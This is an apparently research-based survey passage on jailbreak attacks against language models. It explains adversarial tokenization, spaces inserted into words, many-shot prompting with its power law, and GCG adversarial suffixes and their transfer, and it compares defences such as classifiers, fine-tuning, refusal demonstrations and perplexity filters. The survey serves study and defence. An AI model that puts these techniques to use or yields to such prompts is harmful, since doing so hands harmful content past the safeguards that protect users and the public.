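There are too many cuts to try them all, and random sampling is slow to find an effective one. Geh and colleagues therefore used a search that starts from one cut and, at each step, keeps the small change that makes a chosen compliant opening most probable. They proved that such changes can lead from any cut to any other, but the search may still miss the best cut because it tests only one change at a time.

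The next table compares the results with those of GCG, a method that searches for adversarial suffixes. It gives average StrongREJECT scores on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The scores range from 0 to 1 and are not success rates.

| Model | Standard cut | Adversarial tokenization | GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 | 0.275 | 0.073 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.170 |
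| OLMo 2 | 0.015 | 0.214 | 0.044 |

Changing how the text was split into tokens made all three models more compliant and beat the suffix search on two of them, although the scores were still low. Combining methods sometimes helped. On OLMo 2, AutoDAN, which evolves extra text around a request, scored 0.239 alone and 0.670 with adversarial tokenization added. But on Llama 3, every combination scored lower than adversarial tokenization alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety training had included known jailbreaks, in which case the added text may have made the request easier to recognise.

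Their explanation of the attack resembles Wei and colleagues' account of Base64, except that the mismatch arises with a request in plain English. Pretraining teaches a model to understand text split into tokens in many unusual ways, but nearly all of its safety training uses standard splits.

The toy filter from the detective example would stop this attack because it compares letters, and "murderer" is still there. A safeguard classifier that receives the altered tokens is more vulnerable. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, missed 3.3% of the AdvBench requests with standard cuts and 16.2% with adversarial ones. Google's ShieldGemma missed 53.3% and 63.3%. Geh and colleagues chose the cuts to influence the chat model, not the classifier, so a search aimed at both might do better.

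The method's main limitation is that the attacker has to see the model's probabilities, which the search needs, and submit tokens instead of text. Most people who use a closed model can't do either.

### Breaking a word with spaces

A user in an ordinary chat window can force a tokenizer to split a word differently by adding a space inside it. Common tokenizers separate text at spaces before they merge any characters, so "murd erer" can't produce the same tokens as "murderer". The space changes the text, but a person can still read it easily.

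Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, used spaces to test why small spelling changes get past safety training. They tested five open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They measured refusal using the scores a model gives to possible first tokens of its answer, subtracting the highest score among tokens such as "Sure" from the highest among tokens such as "Sorry". A positive difference means the model leans towards refusing.

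A search then added up to 20 spaces to each of 50 harmful requests, placing each space where it reduced this difference most. The difference turned negative for 80% to 100% of the requests that a model had leaned towards refusing, depending on the model.

A changed first token does not always lead to a harmful answer. Li and colleagues had another model judge 167 of the responses from four of the models, and reported that 48% were harmful. This included 18% that fully met the request and 30% that the judge considered only partly harmful, with significant caveats. In the other 52%, the model leaned towards a compliant opening but still avoided harm.

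The high rate of changed first tokens mainly shows that the search worked as designed. Two comparisons give better evidence that the broken words are the cause. On one model, unusual Unicode characters that added tokens without splitting the sensitive words had less than half the effect of spaces. In another test, Li and colleagues altered a single word in each request, up to 200 times. On Llama 3.1 8B, altering a sensitive word avoided the usual refusal phrases for 40.9% of requests, compared with 13.3% for a neutral word.

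Altering a sensitive word may also work by making the request less clear, since a model has no reason to refuse a request it hasn't understood. When Li and colleagues asked the models to identify 20 broken-up sensitive words, the models succeeded only 30% to 60% of the time. Altering sensitive words had an advantage on all six models in this test when success was measured by the absence of refusal phrases, but on only four when another model judged whether the answers were harmful. Some of the apparent successes were therefore probably cases where the model misunderstood the request.

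Li and colleagues also checked whether safety training data lacks deliberately broken-up prompts, as mismatched generalisation predicts. They scanned 30,000 examples in three public safety-training datasets and found none. Their scanner caught every artificial test prompt with ten or more added spaces, but only 53% of those with six and 30% of those with three, so it could have missed lighter changes. The datasets are also only stand-ins for the private ones that developers use.

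### Why reasoning can restore the refusal

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This can undo an encoding, because the model may first restate the request in ordinary words. Once "murderer" appears in the reasoning in its usual form, the model is back in a situation its safety training covered.

Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 4B, a small model that can run with or without reasoning. With reasoning, the success rate of character-level attacks fell from 5.5% to 1.5%. In their examples, the model without reasoning treated a garbled word as a typo and discussed it. With reasoning, it named the intended word, identified the request as dangerous and refused. Mistral 7B, which has no built-in reasoning, did the same in one example when a system prompt told it to analyse the request first.

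This is limited evidence. Out of 200 requests, the two rates are eleven successes and three, on one small model.

The timing of decoding can explain both this result and the seemingly conflicting finding that models that decode better are easier to attack with codes. A model that decodes a request silently while already answering may never produce the text that would trigger a refusal. The original token smuggling jailbreak relied on this late decoding. Reasoning lets the model decode the request before it starts to answer. It should help less against role-play, where the request is already readable.

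### Defences and their error rates

The surest defence against adversarial tokenization is to accept only text, so that the service's own tokenizer splits it. A developer who has to accept tokens can convert them back into text and tokenize it again. This can lose information, because different tokens sometimes stand for the same text. Geh and colleagues counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2's vocabulary and 309,862 in Llama 3's. Neither measure protects an open model, because the person running it controls the input.

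Other disguises need a program that restores normal spelling. In Li and colleagues' tests, reversing leetspeak and odd capitals brought back 60% to 100% of the refusals lost to those disguises. On four of the five models, the program restored none of the refusals lost to added spaces. Added spaces are harder to identify, and the samples were small.

Adding altered requests to safety training could address a lack of suitable examples, but in one study it mostly taught Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 to refuse more requests of every kind. Li and colleagues trained models to refuse altered requests and then attacked them with up to 200 variations of each harmful request. The attack success rate on Gemma 3 fell from 14.0% to 1.5%, but the share of harmless questions it refused rose from 6.0% to 66.8%. For Llama 3.1, that share rose from 7.2% to 66.8%.

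Preference training avoided this side effect but didn't reliably stop the attacks. It worked best on Mistral, where the attack success rate fell from 35% to 28%. In repeated runs on a smaller dataset, the rate ranged from 20% to 37%. The missing examples are therefore at most part of the explanation. However, Li and colleagues adjusted only a small number of parameters, and more thorough training might work better.

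A separate classifier did best in their comparison. Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate from 37% to 10% on Llama and from 35% to 7% on Mistral, and raised refusals of harmless questions by less than one percentage point. But a classifier has to read whatever the model can read. Wei and colleagues point out that a classifier that can't decode Base64 couldn't flag a request written in it.

Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, avoid this problem by detecting the encoding without decoding it. A tokenizer has long tokens for common words but splits unfamiliar strings into short ones. In their example, GPT-4o's tokenizer turns a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts each letter by three places, the passage has the same length but takes 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token. Their filter flags any prompt that averages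 fewer characters per token than a threshold, which is 2.92 for this tokenizer. The filter adds almost no computation, because the service has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

They tested the filter on about 20,000 ordinary English prompts and five encoded versions of each: Base64, binary, leetspeak, reversed text and the letter-shifting cipher. The filter's overall accuracy was 99.7% to 99.9% with the tokenizers of four model families. They appear to have set the thresholds on the same prompts, so accuracy on new ones could be lower.

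Zychlinski and Kainan don't give a rate of false alarms, but their results allow an estimate. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter's accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings. The same ordinary prompts appear in every comparison, so the identical figures suggest that most of the errors are ordinary prompts wrongly flagged. Since these prompts make up half of each comparison, the filter would flag about 0.8% of them. If one prompt in 10,000 were an encoded attack, there would be about 80 false alarms for each attack. The filter also can't distinguish a harmful request from a programmer's harmless question about Base64 text.

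The filter works less well in languages such as Chinese and Arabic. Ordinary text in these languages has few characters per token, as encoded English does, so the filter misclassifies it as encoded. Zychlinski and Kainan add a second tokenizer, from the older model GPT-2, to recognise these scripts, but they didn't test encoded Chinese or Arabic.

The filter should also have trouble with disguises made of ordinary words, such as Handa and colleagues' word-substitution cipher, which would leave the average almost unchanged. A single split word in a long message would also barely change the average. For messages that are only partly encoded, Zychlinski and Kainan propose checking a few tokens at a time. In their one example, a five-token window picks out a piece of Base64 in normal text, but they give no error rates for this method.

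## Many-shot prompting

In many-shot prompting, the attacker puts a long series of invented dialogues before a plainly worded request. In each dialogue, or shot, a user asks for something forbidden and an assistant provides it. When the model reaches the real request, it tends to continue the pattern. The attack needs a large context window. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Anthropic researchers, notes that the largest windows grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, enough for several novels.

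### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. If a prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model will usually translate that word, even without an instruction to do so. The examples change which tokens are likely to come next but leave the model's weights unchanged, so the effect disappears in a new conversation without them.

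More examples generally help. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) cites experiments in which models improved consistently with up to a million tokens of examples. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) found that the benefit depended on the task. When a model only had to find the examples most similar to the new question, the best models did well with up to 64,000 tokens. When it had to draw on all the examples, many models already did much worse at 16,000.

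An attacker can use this ability against safety training. In the detective-novel example, the attacker writes a hundred short dialogues in which an assistant gives away the endings of other novels, and then asks who the murderer is. The model is likely to refuse if the question stands alone, but much less likely to refuse after a hundred similar questions that were all answered.

This is mainly a case of competing objectives, though mismatched generalisation may contribute if safety training included few prompts of this length.

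### Results from one shot to 205

Anil and colleagues used a model without harmlessness training to write hundreds of harmful questions and answers. They shuffled these, formatted them as a conversation, added the real request at the end and sent everything as a single prompt. The table shows how often Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, gave a harmful answer.

| Shots | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
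|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

The longest prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and success rates were still rising at that length. A separate group within the team used its own code to test the attack on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The attack succeeded more often against Claude 2.0 than any other jailbreak in that comparison.

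The number of shots needed depends on the behaviour. Getting Claude 2.0 to insult users who had asked harmless questions took about 8 shots for a success rate above 50% and 256 for a rate above 90%.

Anil and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. With around 128 shots, these models and Claude 2.0 gave psychopathic answers to a personality questionnaire almost every time. This is weaker evidence than the results in the table, because the questions only called for a yes or no. A model that gives a psychopathic one-word answer might still refuse to write harmful instructions.

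The examples didn't have to cover the same subject as the request. For requests about deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but a mixture of every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. In most other categories, leaving out the subject of the request weakened the attack, but adding more examples still strengthened it. Anil and colleagues suggest that a long and varied enough set of examples could serve as a universal jailbreak.

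### The power law

An attack with a short prompt can have a success rate of 0% whether it is close to working or nowhere near it. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular compliant answer, whether or not it would have produced that answer. They report this probability, p, as the negative log probability (NLL), which is −ln p. A certain answer has an NLL of 0, and less likely answers have higher values.

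The average NLL fell in a regular way as the number of shots, n, increased:

NLL(n) = C × n^(−α)

C is the value at one shot, and α determines how fast the value falls. This relationship is a power law, which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The line's height depends on C and its slope depends on α.

Suppose C is 4 and α is 0.5. With 4 shots, the NLL is 4/√4 = 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.14. With 64 shots, it is 4/√64 = 0.5, or a probability of about 0.61. Halving the NLL always takes four times as many shots, so each further halving requires more additional examples than the last.

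The full equation adds a constant, K, which limits what more shots can achieve. If K were 2 in this example, the probability could not rise above 0.14, however long the prompt.

The probabilities in the example are realistic only for short answers, such as yes or no. For harmful instructions several sentences long, the NLLs in the study were in the hundreds, because even a model that always complies is extremely unlikely to produce any particular wording. For these longer answers, the law describes how quickly the examples in the prompt take effect but doesn't directly give the success rate.

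Harmless tasks, including logic puzzles and trivia questions, follow similar laws. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, shows the curves for the attack and the harmless tasks side by side. The similarity suggests that the attack uses ordinary in-context learning, although two processes can follow similar curves without sharing a mechanism.

Anil and colleagues also show how a power law could arise in a simplified model where one part of the network averages a signal from every shot. With n shots, the average typically differs from its long-run value by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Differences in opposite directions cancel out to a first approximation, leaving an effect proportional to their square, so the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Real models don't all follow this rate. Within the Claude 2.0 family,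 larger models learned faster from the examples, so Anil and colleagues expected them to be more vulnerable.

### Why safety training left the slope unchanged

Anil and colleagues measured the power law at several points during Claude's later training, as it learned from both sample answers and preferences. Training raised C, which made the model less likely to give a harmful answer when the prompt contained few shots. But it didn't reduce α, so each additional shot remained as effective as before.

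C probably depends on how unlikely a harmful answer is when the prompt contains few examples, and training a model to refuse makes such an answer less likely. The slope probably depends on how quickly the model learns from its prompt, which ordinary safety training doesn't discourage. Developers want to keep this ability because users rely on it for harmless tasks. If harmful and harmless examples work through the same mechanism, as Anil and colleagues suspect, it may be hard to stop a model learning from harmful examples without weakening its ability to learn from harmless ones.

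They next trained models on many-shot attacks of up to ten shots, each followed by a harmless answer, and tested them on prompts of up to 30 shots. C rose again, but the slope hardly changed. After enough of this training, harmless examples no longer made a harmless answer more likely, presumably because the model had already learned to give one. Harmful examples still made a harmful answer more likely.

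In the invented example, doubling C to 8 means that reaching an NLL of 0.5 takes 256 shots instead of 64. That would be enough protection if the context window held only 200 shots. Reducing the slope, α, would help much more. With C still at 4, halving α to 0.25 would raise the number of shots to 4,096, and with α at zero, no number of shots would be enough.

Raising C is also easier to undo. Anil and colleagues added a compliant opening to every answer in the prompt, a technique that exploits competing objectives, and this made the attack more effective at every length they tested. If such an addition halved C, it would cancel the benefit of training that had doubled it. Adding adversarial suffixes instead helped greatly when the prompt had no examples, but much less when it was long.

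### Longer training examples and input cleaning

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, report that training can flatten the slope after all. Panickssery had also worked on the original study. The pair used Llama 3.1 8B with prompts of up to 8,192 tokens and trained it on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that ended in a refusal or a polite answer.

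They also tested input cleaning. Chat models use special tokens to mark whether the user or the assistant is speaking. A company that hosts a model can delete these tokens from a user's text, so an attacker has to label the invented speakers some other way.

The table shows the percentage of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge model, labelled inappropriate. Each figure is based on 100 attacks, with 28 shots for the third set of harmful questions and 48 for the others.

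| Test set | No defence | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Cleaning alone was enough for the harmful questions but not for the insults, while fine-tuning worked on all four sets. After fine-tuning, more shots no longer made inappropriate answers more likely on three of the sets. They still did on the first set, though more slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work on the first set at about 256 shots, or roughly 32,000 tokens, which is around four times the length of the longest prompts they used.

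Input cleaning may protect larger models less. In the original study, changing the speaker labels didn't reduce the slope for Claude 2.0, and the attack seemed to become slightly more effective. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model resisted partly because it couldn't make sense of unfamiliar labels.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the success of fine-tuning to their training data, which included attacks with many different labels. The length of the training examples may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65, depending on the type of attack, and tested on no more than 48, so they never tested their model on an attack longer than those in its training data. The results show that training can flatten the slope over the lengths it covers, but an attacker could use a longer prompt.

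The fine-tuning did little damage to ordinary in-context learning when tested. The model had to infer from examples that it should replace each digit in a row of ones and zeros with the word "odd" or "even", and it did so as well as before. But this task is simple, and the training data included number sequences specifically to preserve the ability. A harder task that depends on many examples might reveal a loss.

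Fine-tuning also reduced refusals of harmless requests and made no significant difference on a standard conversation test. The main drawback appeared in long, harmless conversations. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared pairs of responses to prompts from real users, it chose the original model's response 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%. Its ratings of single responses did not favour the original model in this way. The fine-tuned model gave fewer explanations and lists, and Ackerman and Panickssery think more varied training conversations would reduce the difference.

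### Adding warnings and refusals to the prompt

A company can also add text to a user's prompt without changing the model. Anil and colleagues tested this on Claude 2.0 against 205-shot attacks. Placing examples of refusals before the prompt cut the attacks' success rate only from 61% to 54%. Placing warnings before and after the prompt cut it to 2%. The researchers didn't measure how the warnings affected harmless requests.

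In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar reduction with a single refusal. Their method, SafeEnd, adds one harmful question and a refusal after the user's request. On Llama 3.1 8B, many-shot attacks succeeded 63.5% of the time without a defence, 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. Position may also explain why Anil and colleagues' refusals, which came before the attack, had so little effect.

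Chen and colleagues describe each harmful example as acting like a small step of training on harmful data, and the refusal as a step in the opposite direction. By itself, this doesn't explain why position matters, because the steps would add up to the same total in any order. Text closer to the answer must also have more influence.

The defence made Llama only slightly more likely to refuse harmless questions, with refusals rising from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. But all four attacks in the study predate SafeEnd, so it is unclear how well the defence would work against someone who knew about the added refusal.

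The study also gives newer figures for many-shot prompting without a defence. On HarmBench, the attack succeeded on 10.2% of requests to GPT-4o and 10.5% of those to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Crescendo, in which an attacker escalates a real conversation step by step, succeeded on 46.0% and 57.0%. With 256 shots, many-shot prompting reached 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. Success still tended to rise with prompt length, but on Llama it peaked at 64 shots.

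These models were much more resistant than Claude 2.0, although the two studies used different requests and judges. The shot counts are also uncertain, because Chen and colleagues label their main results 32-shot, but the figures for Llama and Qwen2.5 match those they report elsewhere for 64 and 256 shots. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results don't settle how well the attack works on the leading models of late 2026.

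### A few examples or a long harmless text

Researchers had tried priming models with a few harmful examples before context windows became large. Many-shot prompting extends this method, and the power law has no threshold where "few" becomes "many". In practice, though, safety training is often enough to stop the short version. Four examples had almost no effect on Claude 2.0 in the misuse tests, and they mostly failed against Llama 3.1 8B even without extra training. Insults were easier to elicit, and adding a second jailbreak technique could reduce the number of examples needed.

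A long prompt can also weaken refusals when it contains no harmful examples, and so no pattern of compliance for the model to continue. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker places a harmful request before thousands of tokens of harmless text on a related subject. For the detective novel, this could be an essay on the history of crime fiction.

Many-shot prompting puts the request last, so that the model answers it as the next item in the series, whereas the haystack method worked best with the request at the beginning. Moving it to the end made the attack much less effective. Shah and colleagues suggest that safety training mostly contains requests followed immediately by a refusal, so a prompt with a long passage after the request is unlike what the model was trained on. If so, this would be a case of mismatched generalisation. They recommend that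 developers put the user's request at the end of long prompts, but this would not help against many-shot prompting, which already puts it there.

The next table compares the methods on 80 requests from HarmBench.

| Model | Plain request | Many-shot | Long harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 45.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 12.5% | 54.5% |
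| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 50.0% | 28.8% |

Harmless text did better than many-shot prompting on three of the four models. But many-shot prompting did worse than a plain request on Qwen and Mistral, so this version of the attack may not have suited them well. Chen and colleagues reported 39.5% for the same Qwen model on HarmBench, compared with 22.5% here. On Mistral, the harmless text didn't beat the plain request either. The model refused less often, but it also became less able to carry out the request.

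Shah and colleagues describe context length as a main cause of the failure. Their results show that content matters too, because irrelevant text had much less effect on Llama than related text of the same length. They also calculate that longer prompts use a fixed token budget more efficiently than repeated sampling with short prompts, which has its own scaling law.

### How much expertise the attack needs

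Many-shot prompting mainly requires a large supply of examples, and no access to a model's weights or knowledge of tokens. Anil and colleagues generated their examples with a model that had no harmlessness training. They say that similar open models are available to anyone, and that people could also write the examples by hand. The attacker doesn't need to know much about the subject of the request either, because a varied set of examples can work on a subject it doesn't cover.

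Sending the examples takes slightly more skill. According to Anil and colleagues, the basic attack needs an API, the interface through which programs use a model, because chat websites such as ChatGPT didn't let users insert invented replies from the assistant. Using an API takes basic programming, but far less skill than a gradient-based attack. The API may not always be necessary, because Claude 2.0 also learned from dialogues with unusual speaker labels, which a user can type into an ordinary message.

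Someone who has assembled a set of examples can share it like any other template, so the next user needs even less skill. But a 70,000-token prompt is about 75 times as long as the average prompt in the later DAN family, which makes it awkward to post on a forum or paste into a chat window. The repeated dialogues also give a company an obvious pattern to look for.

Technical knowledge matters more for studying the attack than for carrying it out. Measuring the power law requires the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, and Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google's models because Google didn't provide these probabilities. An attacker doesn't need these measurements and can keep adding dialogues until the model complies or the context window is full.

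## Token-level optimisation

Token-level optimisation uses a program to search for text that makes a model more likely to give a compliant answer. Someone with the model's weights can do this because they can compute how probable any answer is. The result is usually an adversarial suffix of about 20 tokens. Most suffixes look like gibberish that nobody would come up with by hand.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Geh and colleagues compared adversarial tokenization with GCG.

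### The target and the loss

Zou and colleagues' search measures how close the model is to complying by the probability of a short affirmative opening that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is the name of the murderer" in the detective-novel example. The probability of a complete forbidden answer would be a poor measure, because a model can comply in many different wordings and each target would fit only one request. Like Wei and colleagues' plain-English instruction to begin with agreement, this method exploits competing objectives, but GCG searches for whatever tokens make the opening most probable.

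"Sure" alone would be too easy a target. A suffix that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" likely, but the model wouldn't answer the question.

GCG minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the opening's probability:

L = −ln p(opening | request + suffix)

The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of this product, which turns it into a sum with one term per token. Suppose the opening has eight tokens, and the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 and each of the other seven a probability of 0.9. The loss is 6.9 for the first token plus 0.7 for the other seven combined, or 7.6. A suffix that raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged lowers the loss to 1.4.

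Nearly all the difficulty in this example lies in the first token. In *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that the first token was also the main obstacle in real searches. They changed the search to target that token alone before targeting the whole opening, without increasing the total number of steps. On Llama 2, this raised the success rate on new requests from 19.5% to 39.0%.

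### Why the search has to test its guesses

An attacker can fool an image classifier by making many pixels slightly lighter or darker, whichever lowers the loss. An attacker can't change a suffix gradually like this, because each position must hold one whole token.

An attacker also cannot try every possible suffix. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^20, or about 10^90, possible 20-token suffixes. Even changing only one token allows 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 substitutions, and the attacker would have to run the model on all of them to find the best one.

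GCG uses the gradient to shortlist token substitutions. The software can represent a token as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. The model's calculations also work with fractions in this list, although no text corresponds to them. The gradient therefore measures how quickly the loss would change if the entry for any other token rose slightly above zero. One calculation gives this rate for every token at every position. At each of the 20 positions, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the steepest predicted fall in loss, giving 5,120 possible substitutions.

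These predictions can be wrong because the gradient is reliable only for tiny changes. Substituting a token is a large change, taking one entry from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 0, so a token predicted to lower the loss may increase it. GCG therefore picks 512 of the 5,120 candidates at random, runs the model on each to find its true loss, and keeps the best. It then repeats the process with a new gradient. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, or 256,000 test runs, for one request on one model.

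GCG benefits from considering every position at each step. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, picks one position and tests replacements only there. With the same number of tests, AutoPrompt got Llama 2 to output an exact harmful string in 3% of cases, compared with 57% for GCG. The gap was smaller when any compliant answer counted, with 45% for AutoPrompt and 56% for GCG.

### One suffix for many requests

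To make a suffix universal, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for 25 harmful requests and searched for a single suffix that lowered the total. They included each new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They then tested the suffix on 100 requests not used in the search. It succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and on 84% with Llama 2.

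Someone who has a model's weights hardly needs an adversarial suffix, because they could remove the model's refusals by training it further, as Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. A suffix is more valuable if it also works on models whose weights the attacker can't get.

### Using a suffix on another model

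A suffix made on one model transfers if it also works on another. Several years before ChatGPT, *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) warned that an attack that works on any input can spread widely and be used without access to the target's weights. An expert could run the search once on an open model and post the result, and a lay user would only have to paste it after a request.

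Zou and colleagues tried to make suffixes transfer between models by summing losses over several models as well as several requests. They optimised the suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open models, and then tested them on closed models with 388 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
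|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asking for an affirmative opening | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes made on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| At least one of these four suffixes works | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

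The suffixes did much better than asking for the same kind of opening in words, except on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that the suffixes worked well on the GPT models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. The results in the last row partly reflect the four attempts allowed at each request. For PaLM-2, the researchers also checked eight answers to each prompt.

When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request by hand, and nearly all of these requests then succeeded. Some of the attack's success therefore came from rewording, a skill that lay users already have.

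A longer search doesn't always make a suffix transfer better. In one run by Zou and colleagues, success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, probably because the suffix overfitted to the models used to make it. *AnchorRep* (2026) found something similar when moving suffixes between requests on Mistral 7B. Suffixes from searches that ended with a high loss still worked on 71.3% of other requests, and suffixes from only ten search steps worked on 30%. But Mistral 7B seems easy to attack, since it complied with 58% of plain requests in Shah and colleagues' study.

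In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions on each of four small open models. Some suffixes failed on the question they were made for but worked on others. Similarity in meaning between two questions explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix transferred between them. The way a suffix shifted the model's internal activations predicted transfer better.

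Transfer between models also depended on direction. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the more resistant model, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama. If this holds more widely, a weakly protected open model would be a poor choice for developing attacks on a well-protected closed one.

### Transfer to newer models

By 2024, Liu and colleagues were describing direct transfer as limited, and they cited evidence that models trained on human preferences resisted it. However, they found that suffixes from other models could be useful starting points for a new search. A search on Llama 2 that began with a suffix from Mistral succeeded on 28.9% of new requests, compared with 19.5% for an ordinary GCG search. This method needs the target's weights, so it can't help someone who only has chat access to a closed model.

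*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested transfer to more recent models by optimising suffixes on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and using them unchanged on seven others. The suffixes succeeded in roughly a quarter to a third of cases on larger Qwen3 models. They largely failed on models from other families, though on Gemini 2.5 Flash universal suffixes succeeded 7.7% of the time and suffixes made for a single task 1.9%. These rates overstate the attack's overall success, because the test included only cases where the search had succeeded on the original model.

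These attacks were prompt injections, so the rates for jailbreaks could differ. The search also used only one source model, whereas Zou and colleagues had got better results on some targets by combining several. The low rates still strongly suggest that a suffix optimised on one small open model will not work reliably across frontier models.

Developers may also be able to disable a shared suffix without replacing the model. *Snare* (2026) studies a defence that trains a small set of parameters added to the model. Suffixes made on the original models worked well on those models but never on the adapted versions. The defence was designed to disrupt suffix searches, so an ordinary update might not have the same effect.

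If suffixes no longer transfer well, a lay user gains little from copying one. The search code is easier to reuse, since anyone with a suitable computer can run it on an open model, but doing so doesn't give them access to a closed model.

### Filtering out gibberish

A gibberish suffix is easy to detect, because a language model can measure how predictable a text is. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens, its logarithm is the average negative log probability of the tokens:

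ln(perplexity) = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)

If every token in a text had a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity would be 20, as though each token were picked from 20 equally likely ones. Ordinary prose is fairly predictable, so its perplexity is low. GCG chooses the tokens in a suffix for their effect on the answer, whether or not they fit together, so each token tends to be very improbable after the one before it.

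Jain and colleagues built a filter that rejects any prompt with a perplexity above a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so the filter let every plain harmful request through and rejected only strange text. It would therefore be little use against role-play or persuasion, but it caught every GCG attack on four open models and 99% of those on a fifth.

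In a long prompt, ordinary text can hide a suffix by lowering the prompt's overall perplexity. Suppose a prompt has 180 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1/20, and 20 suffix tokens, each with a probability of 1/50,000. The suffix alone has a perplexity of 50,000, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 44. A second version of the filter avoids this problem by checking ten tokens at a time, and it caught every attack on all five models.

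The filters also flagged harmless prompts. On a standard set of ordinary instructions, the basic filter flagged 6.3% on average, and the version with ten-token windows flagged 8.9%. With one model, the windowed version flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to reject about one ordinary prompt in ten, and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

An attacker who knows about the filter can search for a suffix that is both effective and predictable. Jain and colleagues tried this by combining two losses:

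L = (1 − α) × L(opening) + α × L(perplexity)

A larger α puts more weight on predictable text. With α at 0.1, the suffixes almost always passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the filter that used ten-token windows. With α above 0.1, the attack was no more successful than a plain request. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten raised the attack's success rate from 32% to 52% and the share of suffixes that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. The filter made the attack much harder but did not stop it. Jain and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to the weak search methods available in 2023 and leave open whether better ones would succeed.

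### Readable suffixes

Later methods produced more natural text. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes AutoDAN, which Geh and colleagues also tested, as a search that produces fluent prompts. These should be harder for a gibberish filter to catch, because their words are likely to follow one another in ordinary writing.

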